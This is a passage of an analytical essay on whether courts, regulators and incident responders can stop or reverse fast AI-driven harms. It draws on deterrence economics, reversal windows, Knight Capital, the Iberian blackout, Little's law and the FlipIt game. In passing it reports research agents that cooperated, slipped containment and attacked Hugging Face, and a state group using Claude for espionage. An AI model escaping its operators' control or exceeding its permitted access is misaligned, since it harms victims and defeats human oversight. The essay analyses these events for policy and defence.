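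An order works only if someone is able to obey it, and this could become the most serious obstacle. An order to OpenAI would have worked only as well as the company's control over its own systems, and OpenAI missed one version of its research model when it shut the others down. If copies of a model were running on stolen computers in several countries, a judge would have to find someone who controlled each one or the networks connecting them.

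### Deterrence and rules made beforehand

A lawyer might object that the slowness of regulators and courts during an emergency proves little if they do most of their work before the harm. Burglary laws deter people who know the police may catch them, and building codes prevent fires without an inspector present. Reed and colleagues describe regulation in roughly these terms, as prescribing how people should carry out an activity and punishing those who cause the harms it is meant to prevent.

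The economics of deterrence support the objection. In the simplest account, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, a company breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose that cutting corners on safety saves €10 million and carries a 20% chance of a €100 million fine. The expected fine is €20 million, so the company should comply. If the fine arrives two years late and the company discounts future costs at 5% a year, the expected fine is still worth about €18 million. A very slow regulator can therefore deter nearly as well as a fast one, as long as it eventually acts.

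The Grok case also offers some evidence that deterrence works, though more clearly for shortening harm than for preventing it. X had little to gain from a long fight with a dozen governments, and it backed down before any of them had finished an investigation. But the threat of punishment already existed in December, and it did not prevent the release of the tool.

The calculation assumes somebody who can pay, whom the authorities can find, and who knows that they are taking a risk. Several kinds of actor do not fit:

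- The state-backed group that Anthropic caught using Claude for espionage in 2025 had little to fear from a foreign court. Its members might face charges if they travelled abroad, but their own government was unlikely to hand them over.
- A small criminal gang may have nothing to lose. If it could cause €1 billion of damage and owns €50,000, a larger fine adds nothing to the threat, although prison might.
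- A company can cause harm that it never seriously considered. When OpenAI's staff let the test run on after the alert of 27 June, there is no sign that anyone had weighed a possible fine against the benefit of continuing.
- An agent that has escaped its operators' control cannot pay a fine or go to prison. The law can reach it only through the people responsible for it, and once it is loose they may be unable to stop it.

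Deterrence can still help with the last two, because the prospect of liability gives a company reason to contain and monitor its agents before anything goes wrong. This is probably the courts' most useful contribution, and California's suit against OpenAI may lead other companies to spend more on containment. But deterrence works only while the dangerous systems belong to companies that stand to lose from a penalty. Once similar models are free to download, people whom courts can't penalize can run them too.

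Rules made in advance also have to specify what people should do, and rules for agents often don't yet. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically about AI agents, and that the AI Act does not define the term. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes over time in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That is a strict rule on paper, but it does little to help a company decide which actions its agent may take unsupervised.

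Slow courts don't make law useless, because law can still deter harm. But deterrence doesn't help people catch harm from a brief episode in time. If deterrence fails, someone has to respond within minutes or hours, and regulators can rarely act that fast.

### Time enough to intervene

One way around the problem is to make the decision earlier, while there is still time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By this definition, an official with full legal power to shut down a system does not control it if the harm is complete before the official hears of it.

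They propose that each AI company publish two figures for every new generation of its models: how long it took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Neither figure shows that a model is safe, they acknowledge, because a long check can still be a bad one. They care most about whether the company starts the next step with questions from the last one unanswered, which they call "review debt". They therefore want each company to commit in advance to the work it must finish before going on, including the review of any serious incident.

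A commitment to keep tests off until someone independent had explained the last incident might have made a difference in early July, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests without having worked out why its agents were cooperating. It would have delayed the restart, which came two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The tests were already off, so nobody would have had to react at machine speed.

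Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each company to have an internal supervisor whom it neither pays nor can dismiss. The supervisor could stop a short list of actions, including starting very large training runs and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A written contract would allow a brief emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and would give the company a fast appeal. In their view, no leading AI company has yet said who outside the company can stop any of its actions.

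Part of this would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI believed its agents were contained and never asked anybody for permission to let them out. A regulator may also have the power to stop something and not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Its supervisor had broad powers and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of them. They add that no supervisor can help once a system acts faster than people can respond, so letting such a system run should count as an irreversible decision that needs two people's consent. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the idea, though their argument doesn't depend on any particular tool.

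In the United States, the debate in 2026 has been about who should have the power to block an AI model and what they would have to prove. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

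A demanding standard is defensible because blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars, and a government that could do so on suspicion might use the power against companies it disliked. Review by a judge is a reasonable safeguard against that.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is hard to meet. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff looked at the agents' activity and saw no need to stop it. A government lawyer with the same evidence would have had to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen. By the time the danger was obvious, the agents would have been a few hours from finishing. A small chance of an enormous loss can justify a costly stop, but it is hard to describe as an imminent risk.

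A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The government could block risky training runs, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would keep the model out of that work even if nobody had yet filed a case, whereas the leaked bill lets the model go ahead until the government wins in court. Sixty days would be too short for a dispute as slow as Amazon's, which took 125 days to reach a first order, but it would give a regulator time to read the test results and ask a judge for an emergency order.

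## Which harms can be reversed, and for how long

An emergency order like the one against Waledac can stop a harm quickly, but it does not undo the damage already done. Whether anyone can reverse that damage depends on the kind of harm and often on how soon the victim acts.

### Stopping, containing, reversing and compensating

When people say that they have dealt with an incident, they may mean any of four things:

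- Stopping ends the harmful action.
- Containing keeps an attack from spreading further.
- Reversing restores the state that existed before the harm.
- Compensating gives the victim something, usually money, for a loss that remains.

Harm can remain after the action that caused it has been stopped or contained. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital halted a faulty program 45 minutes after it began buying and selling shares by mistake, but most of the trades stood. In July 2026, Hugging Face kept the attacking agents from getting any further by cutting off their network access, but this did not undo their copying of private source code.

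Compensation comes close to reversal when the loss is only money. A customer who loses $10,000 to a thief is about as well off as before once the bank repays the money, though the bank is now $10,000 poorer. Compensation is a much weaker substitute for reversal when the loss is a patient's privacy.

Many harms can be reversed only for a limited time, called the reversal window. Somebody has to notice the harm and act before the window closes. Stopping the AI system quickly doesn't extend the window. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account and stops two seconds later, the company still has to find the mistake before someone transfers the money out of that account.

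A single agent can cause harms that stay reversible for very different lengths of time. Nannini and colleagues list the changes that agents make outside their own software, including sending emails, writing files, carrying out transactions, modifying databases and posting content. Suppose an accounting agent deletes an invoice, pays the wrong supplier and emails the payroll file to a stranger, all in the same minute. The company may be able to recall the payment that afternoon and restore the invoice a month later, but it can't reverse the disclosure of salaries once the stranger has read the file.

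| Harm | Possible remedy | Limit on reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or encrypted data | Restoring a backup | Lasts until the last clean backup expires or an attacker destroys it |
| Bank transfer to a criminal | Freezing the money and returning it | Lasts until someone withdraws the money or sends it on |
| Cryptocurrency theft | Persuading or forcing whoever holds the coins to return them | Nobody can cancel a confirmed transfer |
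| Mistaken share trade | Cancellation by the exchange | About 30 minutes to ask, and only if the price was far from normal |
| Power cut | Restarting the grid | No fixed limit, but other harm builds up during the wait |
| Disclosed secret or copied AI model | None for what others already have | Ends when somebody obtains a copy |
| Death | None | No window at all |

### Deleted data and attacks on backups

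A backup's reversal window is how long a company keeps it. If a company copies its data every night and keeps each copy for 30 days, it can restore a file that someone deleted last week and lose at most a day's changes.

Hidden changes to files are harder to reverse than deletions. If a company keeps its 30 most recent nightly backups, and an intruder changes a file on the first day and stays hidden for 122 days, the median Mandiant reports for espionage, all 30 backups will contain the change by the time anyone finds out. Even if the company had kept a backup from before the break-in, restoring from it would erase four months of work. To keep that work, staff would have to identify which changes were the intruder's.

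Criminals have also learned to attack backups. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key, but a company with good backups can refuse to pay. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups systematically targeted victims' ability to recover. They deleted backups from cloud storage and attacked identity services, the systems that check who may log in. They also attacked the software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine, which let them disable all of them at once. Kutscher writes that victims are left to "pay or rebuild".

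The groups he names include those behind Akira and Qilin, the first two ransomware variants listed in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about online crime. The tactic is therefore not confined to a few obscure gangs.

Attacks like these undermine the usual reason for keeping several copies. Suppose a company has three backups, each with a 10% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if one administrator account can delete all three, and an intruder has a 5% chance of getting control of that account, the risk of losing everything is at least 5%, fifty times as high, and a fourth copy under the same account would hardly reduce it.

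The remedy is to keep at least one backup where someone who takes over the main network cannot reach it. The FBI recommends backing up all of an organisation's data offline or off-site, in a form that nobody can alter or delete. Kutscher advises keeping backup systems separate from the company's ordinary login system. Both measures would also protect against an AI agent that deletes data by mistake, because agents usually work with an employee's or administrator's permissions.

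### How long a payment can be recalled

Money that a victim sends to a criminal by bank transfer often stays in the receiving account for a while, and the receiving bank can freeze it while it is there. Since 2018 an FBI team has sped up requests for these freezes. The victim asks their own bank to recall the transfer and files a complaint online. If the case meets the FBI's criteria, the team passes the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze.

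In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases in which criminals tried to take $1.16 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. They froze 61% of the money in transfers within the United States, according to the FBI leaflet *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. Subtracting the domestic amounts from the totals gives a rate of about 52% for international transfers.

The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but it doesn't break down its results by how quickly they reported the fraud, so its figures can't show how much more money victims lose by waiting an hour or a day. Individual cases do show why delay matters. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. The real lawyers couldn't get help from the receiving bank, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI's team asked for a freeze. If the criminal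 had already moved the money, the team would have had to trace it to a second bank and start again.

A quick report can also help the next victim. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received more than $1.3 million from a house buyer in Missouri. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the sending bank, which recalled the money.

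The 58% applies only to cases the team took on. Americans reported about $21 billion in losses to online crime in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*, and the frozen money was about 3% of that. Many of those losses weren't bank transfers, so the 3% understates what banks can do when they get a prompt report. A freeze also only contains the loss, which isn't reversed until the bank returns the money.

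Automation can make recall harder even when the victim notices at once, because the work of recalling payments grows with their number. The FBI describes thefts in which a criminal takes over a bank account and sends money to 50 or more accounts at several banks simultaneously. A program can send 50 payments within seconds. If one employee has to request each freeze separately and each request takes ten minutes, the fiftieth will go out about eight hours after the first.

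Cryptocurrency removes the bank from this process. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, nobody can cancel it, and only a person who controls the receiving account can send the coins back. Exchanges, which are companies that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, can freeze their customers' accounts. Police sometimes recover stolen coins that have been moved to an exchange, but the thief chooses whether and when to move them there.

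Cryptocurrency scams cost individuals $11.4 billion in 2025, according to FBI data reported by Tom's Hardware. That figure excludes thefts from trading platforms. One platform, Drift, is suspected to have lost $270 million in 2026. The FBI puts much of its effort against cryptocurrency scams into reaching victims before they send more money. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being cheated. It was often too late to reverse the harm already done, but the FBI estimates that its warnings saved these people about $226 million.

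Fraudsters also target desperate victims again by falsely offering to recover their lost funds. *Cryptocurrency Scams*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, cites more than 10,500 complaints about such offers in a year, with losses of about $1.4 billion. Some of the fraudsters posed as staff of the FBI's complaint centre.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A share trade is technically easy to reverse, since the exchange has a record of who bought what from whom and can cancel the trade. But Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because the rules did not allow it to cancel most of its mistaken trades.

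The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, explains what went wrong. Knight installed new trading software before the market opened on 1 August 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The day's new orders activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had traded. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

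Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run the old code too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

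By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It wanted many of the trades cancelled. US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, but they judge the error by the price, regardless of intent. Nasdaq's rule covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012).

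Few of Knight's trades met that test. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, where they were priced at least 30% away from the day's opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The SEC counted only 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

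Firms also have little time to request a cancellation. In 2009, Nasdaq proposed giving them 30 minutes from a trade to ask for a review, in line with its existing practice and with other markets (Federal Register, 2009). MIAX, another exchange group, gives the same limit in its form *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023). With a 30-minute limit, the deadline for Knight's earliest trades would have passed while its system was still making new trades.

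*Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), by the campaign group Better Markets, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC refused to make an exception to the rules and cancel Knight's trades. The refusal was harsh on Knight but reasonable. The other party to each trade might have sold the shares on within seconds, so cancelling the trade would have passed some of the loss to people who had made no mistake. A firm that could cancel any trade it regretted would also have less reason to test its software.

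Regulators tightened the rules for cancelling trades after the Flash Crash of 2010. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in *Introductory Remarks at SEC's Market Technology Roundtable* that this had helped limit the effect of Knight's error on others, but that a firm that makes an error may have to bear a huge loss. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, as Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports, and the SEC had no concrete plans to change the rules afterwards.

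A circuit breaker can pause trading, but it does not cancel trades already made. Knight Capital could sell the shares it had bought, but only at the current market price. The trades could no longer be reversed because other people had already relied on them. A similar problem arises when an AI agent sends a false press release or places an order with a supplier. The company can issue a correction within minutes, but by then readers may have sold their shares and the supplier may have started cutting steel.

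### Secrets, copied models and deaths

A company can change a stolen password in a minute. This ends the thief's access, but it does not undo the disclosure of anything the thief has already read.

Changing passwords and keys is also harder when many organisations depend on the same supplier. Kutscher describes attackers who break into a company that provides online software, steal the keys and access tokens stored there, and use them to enter the customers' systems and steal data on a large scale. A token is a string of characters that lets a program log in without a password. The supplier can repair its own systems in a day, but its customers remain exposed until someone cancels every stolen token. A token that expires after an hour limits this risk even if nobody notices the theft, which is a good reason to avoid the long-lived tokens that attackers look for.

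Some secrets lose their value on their own. A company's quarterly results are worth stealing only until they are published. A person's medical history or the design of a weapon can stay sensitive for decades, and neither can be replaced after a leak.

The theft of an AI model is among the hardest harms to reverse. A trained model consists of files of numbers, and anyone with a complete copy and suitable computers can run it without the developer's permission. Changing the company's passwords doesn't give the developer control over the copy. A court might order a known thief to delete it, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed. The developer therefore needs to stop the copying before it finishes. If the files take 22 hours to transfer and someone cuts the connection after ten, the thief has less than half of them, which is much less useful than a working model.

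A stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear, so the commercial loss may shrink over time. The danger of misuse may not, because a model that can help someone break into hospital networks can still do so after newer models overtake it, unless the hospitals have improved their defences.

Harm to health can be permanent even when engineers fully restore the system that failed. If an attack on a hospital's records delays care and a patient dies as a result, restoring the records and compensating the family will not reverse the death, however quickly the hospital responds.

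### Spain and Portugal lose power in seconds

Knight's mistake took 45 minutes and was mostly permanent, but the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is strong evidence that faster harms are not always harder to undo. AI played no part in the blackout, which was the most severe in the European power system for more than 20 years and happened far too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of Europe's grid operators, gives the final sequence. At 12:32:57 local time, power plants near Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected from the grid. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, and 928 more followed in the next second. The generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, but some had been helping to hold it down, so each loss pushed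 it higher and caused more to disconnect. At 12:33:21 the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnected. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), the system had collapsed completely by 12:33:24, which was 27 seconds after the first disconnection.

Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it manually. About 58% of it was in use just before the collapse, and they had no time to connect the rest. Automatic defences cut off some customers within seconds. That normally helps when there is too little power, but it couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

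The voltage had varied noticeably from about 10:30, which gave operators some warning. They also dealt with two periods of unstable power flows in the half hour before the blackout. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. Operators had managed the grid's earlier problems all morning, but they could not respond quickly enough to the final collapse.

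Recovery began almost immediately. ENTSO-E records that a line from France was carrying power into Spain again by 12:44, and one from Morocco by 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants were able to start without outside electricity. *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the effects on emergency medical services, reports that Spain had 55% of its supply back by 22:55. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22. In Spain, 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00, according to the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). Recovery to that level took about 18 and a half hours, nearly 2,500 times as long as the collapse, which took less than half a minute.

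The recovery succeeded because what was needed to restore the earlier state had survived. Generators disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage, so most of the equipment could be switched on again. The neighbouring grids could still supply power, and no one was trying to prevent the recovery, as an attacker might.

Restoring the electricity did not reverse all of the blackout's harms. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, note eight reported deaths, half of them from hazards such as generator fumes and fires. They also compared deaths from all causes with the number expected without a blackout, and found about 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

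These estimates are uncertain. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage, Spain*, had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths over the same three days, with a range that included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou no longer found a clear excess in Spain, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Even so, restoring power did not reverse all of the outage's consequences.

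How quickly a harm happens doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A spy who copies files over 122 days causes a permanent loss, while a power grid that fails in 27 seconds can be running again the next morning. Speed matters when it leaves too little time to reverse the harm, or when the harm keeps compounding after the action ends.

### Whether most digital harm is recoverable

Digital harm is often recoverable because computers can make perfect copies. A restored database is identical to the one the company backed up. This is an important advantage over many physical harms, such as a burnt painting, which nobody can restore exactly. Most everyday digital incidents, such as a deleted folder or a failed update, are probably recoverable, and even PocketOS got its data back.

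However, the ability to copy data also makes disclosure permanent. A company that keeps ten copies of its customer records is less likely to lose them to deletion, but a thief has ten places to steal them from. Even when most incidents can be reversed, most of the damage may be permanent. If 99 incidents cost $10,000 each and can be fully reversed, and one costs $100 million and can't, then 99% of incidents are recoverable but only about 1% of the damage is.

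Optimism about recovery is also based mainly on organisations that recover one at a time. Suppose 20 specialist teams can each restore one company's systems in a week, and a company can survive for four weeks without its systems. A company that is the only victim recovers easily. If an attack hits 400 companies on the same day, the teams can restore only 80 of them within four weeks, and the other 320 fail even though they have good backups.

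This case is simplified, because many companies can restore their own systems, and once one finds a fix, the others can copy it. But they have little time to do so when a harm can only be reversed within a short window. The FBI team handled 3,900 cases in 2025, or about 15 per working day. If AI agents sent fraudulent transfers from 3,900 organisations in one afternoon, the team would have to do a year's work before the money moved on.

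The blackout shows how much recovery can depend on neighbours not needing help at the same time. Power from France arrived 11 minutes after the collapse. Portugal's two plants that could start without outside electricity managed to do so only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. If France and Morocco had also lost power, Spain would have had to restart using only its own plants, and Portugal could not have drawn power from a partly recovered Spain.

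Damage to the recovery tools causes a similar problem within a single company. Staff may have an intact offline backup but be unable to use it because the instructions are on an encrypted server and they can no longer log in. They would have to rebuild the login system and check that the intruder had not left an account in it before they could safely restore anything else. A company can find such problems in advance by practising a full restoration on spare machines, with its usual login system and administrator accounts switched off.

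## When short attacks outrun defenders

A company that has practised restoring its systems may recover well from one attack but still fall behind if the next arrives before it has finished. An attacker who returns often enough can keep it behind using only brief attacks, because the harm from each can last for weeks and the attacker can repeat them for as long as they work.

### Short actions and lasting harm

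Some harm ends when the action ends. If an AI agent floods a shop's website with requests for ten minutes, customers can't use the site for about ten minutes. If the agent spends those ten minutes stealing an administrator's password, most of the harm comes after it stops.

Harm can outlast an AI system's action when the action starts a process that sustains itself, when people react in ways that cause more harm, or when the attacker keeps a position to use later.

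A worm's copies keep spreading after the system that released them has shut down, and the harm grows by a factor of 2^((D + R)/T) while people respond. Cascading failures also spread on their own. If an attacker had disconnected the first power plants in the Iberian blackout and then done nothing else, the others would probably have disconnected anyway.

People's reactions can prolong the harm from a short attack. Suppose an agent publishes a convincing forged notice that a bank can't pay its depositors. The bank may expose the forgery within an hour, but depositors who expect others to withdraw their money still have a reason to get there first, since no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Even without a forgery, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023. Retaliation between countries carries a similar danger,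 because a government that responds to a false report of an attack by launching a real attack gives its opponent a genuine reason to strike back.

An attacker who keeps a way in, such as a stolen password or a hidden account, can stop acting and still have access. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, cite Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company that intruders broke into in 2000. According to the public database they analysed, Nortel took four years to discover the breach and ten to contain it, and the intruders extracted its trade secrets.

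After the AI system is switched off, somebody still has to clean the infected computers, calm the depositors, or find the stolen password and cancel it. Access that remains after an attack is especially useful to an attacker who plans to return, because keeping it takes almost no effort, while defenders have to find each point of access.

### How many breaches stay open

Suppose an AI system is active for half an hour a day and carries out three successful ten-minute attacks in that time, each on a different company. Each attack leaves behind a hidden account that defenders take 14 days on average to find and remove.

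Little's law, a result about queues that John Little proved in 1961, gives the number of breaches open at any time. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, state it as

L = λW,

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ is the average number that arrive per unit of time and W is the average time each one stays. Here λ is 3 a day and W is 14 days, so an average of 42 breaches are open at once, although the attacker is idle for 98% of the day.

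Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that the law holds because items accumulate waiting time while they are in the queue. Similarly, each open breach adds one day of exposure per day. Each day's three new breaches will eventually add 14 days of exposure each, or 42 in total, so an average of 42 breaches must be open at any time.

The length of the attack doesn't appear in the formula, so if each attack took one minute instead of ten, there would still be 42 open breaches. Speed matters if the attacker uses the time saved to attack more often. Half an hour a day is enough for 30 one-minute attacks, which would leave 420 breaches open. Defenders could halve that number by halving the repair time.

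The law requires less than one might expect. The attacks don't have to come at regular times, and the defenders can repair breaches in any order with any number of teams. But the calculation does rest on several assumptions:

- The arrival rate and the repair time have steady averages over a long period.
- W covers the whole time from the attack to the removal of the intruder. If the clock starts at discovery, L counts only the breaches that somebody knows about.
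- W is a mean, whereas security companies usually publish median dwell times. If nine breaches in ten last 14 days and the tenth lasts 122, the median is 14 days but the mean is about 25, and 74 breaches are open instead of 42.
- Every attack succeeds. If only one in ten does, the attacker needs 30 attempts and five hours a day to keep 42 breaches open.
- Repairing one breach does nothing to prevent or repair the others.

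In practice, the mean time to discover a breach is much longer than the median. Farhang and Grossklags found 150 hacking and malware cases from 2016 or earlier with an exact discovery time. Discovery took 198 days on average, but defenders discovered 72% of the breaches sooner. A few very long intrusions raise the average and account for much of the total exposure.

L is also only an average. In Little and Graves's example, a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days holds 12.5 mothers on average, but a ward with only 13 beds would often run out.

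Little also proved an exact version of his law for a limited period, so it applies to a short campaign without requiring steady averages. If an attacker makes three attacks a day for ten days and then stops, the 30 breaches produce a total of 420 days of exposure. An average of 17.5 breaches are open over the 24 days from the first attack to the last repair, although the attacker has worked for only five hours in total.

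### When repairs can't keep up

The figure of 42 holds only if defenders finish three repairs a day, which takes 42 teams if each repair occupies one team for the full 14 days. With only 28 teams, defenders finish two a day, and the number of breaches waiting for a team grows by about one every day. After 100 days about 100 are waiting, and a new victim waits around 50 days before anyone starts work. The backlog grows for as long as the attacks continue, so it never settles at a steady average.

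This growth is linear, so it is much slower than a worm's. Defenders have weeks to see it coming and hire or train more people. But training an investigator takes a long time, and the attacker can add copies of an AI system much sooner.

Teams can fall far behind even before attacks reach the number they can handle, because attacks sometimes arrive in bunches. In the simplest queue model, attacks and repair times are random and one team repairs one breach at a time. If an average of λ breaches occur each day and the team can repair μ, the average breach stays open for 1/(μ − λ) days. A team that can repair four a day and receives three keeps each one open for a day on average. If attacks rise by 30%, to 3.9 a day, the average eventually rises to ten days. If they rise by a third or more, the team never catches up.

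Something like this may have happened in the autumn of 2026 to incident-response firms, which victims hire to find and remove intruders. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, November 2026) describes how Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks. The response firms he called for help were at capacity. *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that even Google's Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll were struggling.

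*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 response, technology and insurance firms. Most of the firms saw far more breaches in October, and many put the rise at between 30% and 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June. Victims who can't find a firm to help them stay breached for longer, so a shortage of responders increases the number of open breaches even if attacks stop increasing.

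Not every security firm saw the surge. Rapid7's incidents were up 41% on the previous October, but the number of severe ones was level. Its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. Sophos and Huntress reported no rise. However, Sophos billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents, so each one apparently took more work. A team that was already busy 80% of the time would be busy 98% of the time if each incident took 23% more work.

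These firms sell incident response and benefit from reports of high demand. Their figures also use different baselines, and the survey can't show how much of the rise was due to AI. Turning away paying customers is better evidence of a shortage than claiming to be busy, because it costs the firm money.

Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes front-line staff facing attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms at once. An attacker who sets off false alarms can therefore delay the response to other incidents without breaking into anything.

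Criminals can have a backlog too. Sygnia's chief executive told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait patiently. Such a backlog may limit how much money criminals can collect, but it doesn't help victims, who have to wait for both their attackers and the people who could help.

### The FlipIt game

Attackers and defenders can each adjust to what the other does, but Little's law treats attacks as arrivals at a fixed rate. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this adjustment as a game in which two players secretly take the same resource from each other. Three of the paper's four authors worked at the security company RSA, which had suffered a serious breach. The intruders were reportedly after the secrets of organisations that relied on RSA's login tokens.

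The rules are short:

- An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. The defender has it at the start.
- Either player can move at any time. A move takes effect instantly and gives that player control of the whole resource.
- Every move has a cost, even if the player who makes it was already in control.
- Neither player sees the other's moves. In the basic game, the only way to find out who has control is to move.
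- A player's score is the time spent in control minus the cost of the moves.

Van Dijk and colleagues compare the contest between an attacker and a defender to a game in which two people each have a button and a light, and can't see each other's panel. Pressing the button takes control, and the light flashes only if the other player had control. With a password, the attacker takes control by stealing it and the defender by resetting it.

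Suppose that both players move at regular intervals and neither knows when the other started. If the defender makes α₀ moves a month and the attacker makes α₁, and the defender is no faster than the attacker, then

defender's share of the time = α₀ / (2α₁).

An attacker who moves ten times as often as the defender leaves the defender in control 5% of the time. Suppose the attacker steals a password every 3 days and the defender resets it every 30. After each reset, the defender keeps the password until the next theft, which comes a day and a half later on average. The defender therefore controls the password for about 1.5 of every 30 days.

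The game is symmetrical, so a defender who is faster than the attacker gets the corresponding advantage.

| Defender's moves for each attacker move | Defender's share of the time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 95% |

Moves in FlipIt are instantaneous, yet the attacker in the first row controls the resource 95% of the time.

Regular resets are dangerous if the attacker can learn the schedule. The attacker then moves immediately after each reset and keeps control almost all the time, without moving more often than the defender. Learning the schedule can be easy, because someone who has stolen a password can try it from time to time and see when it stops working. The defender is worse informed, since resetting a password doesn't reveal whether anyone had stolen it.

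The defender can respond by resetting at random times, so that the time of the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Against an attacker who moves equally often at regular intervals, this gives the defender control 37% of the time. Against an attacker who is ten times as fast, the figure is 4.8%, so unpredictability alone can't make up for a large difference in pace. Random timing also helps only if the attacker can't watch the resets happen. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) analyses a related game in which the attacker sees everything the defender does. In that game, regular resets are a best reply to randomly timed attacks.

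### Making attacks unprofitable

In FlipIt, a defender can also deter attackers by resetting often enough. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule keeps control, on average, for at most half the interval between resets. If that control is worth less than the cost of an attack, the attacker does better by giving up.

Suppose control of a company's server is worth $100 a day to a criminal. If each break-in takes human experts and costs $5,000, the criminal needs 50 days of control to break even. The company can make these attacks unprofitable by resetting the server every three months, because a criminal who doesn't know the schedule would keep control for about 45 days on average. But the fastest AI run against AISI's hardest test network cost about $50, which half a day of control would cover. To make a $50 attack unprofitable, the company would have to reset the server more than once a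 day, or more than twice a day if the criminal knew the schedule.

A real attack would probably cost more than that test run. Still, if attacks cost half as much, a defender has to reset twice as often, and can afford to only if resets become cheaper too. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using virtual machines, simulated computers that a company can replace with a clean copy much more easily than it can rebuild a physical one.

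This reasoning applies to attackers who weigh costs against gains. An agent pursuing a badly specified goal might carry on at a loss, and a government might pay far more for access than a criminal would.

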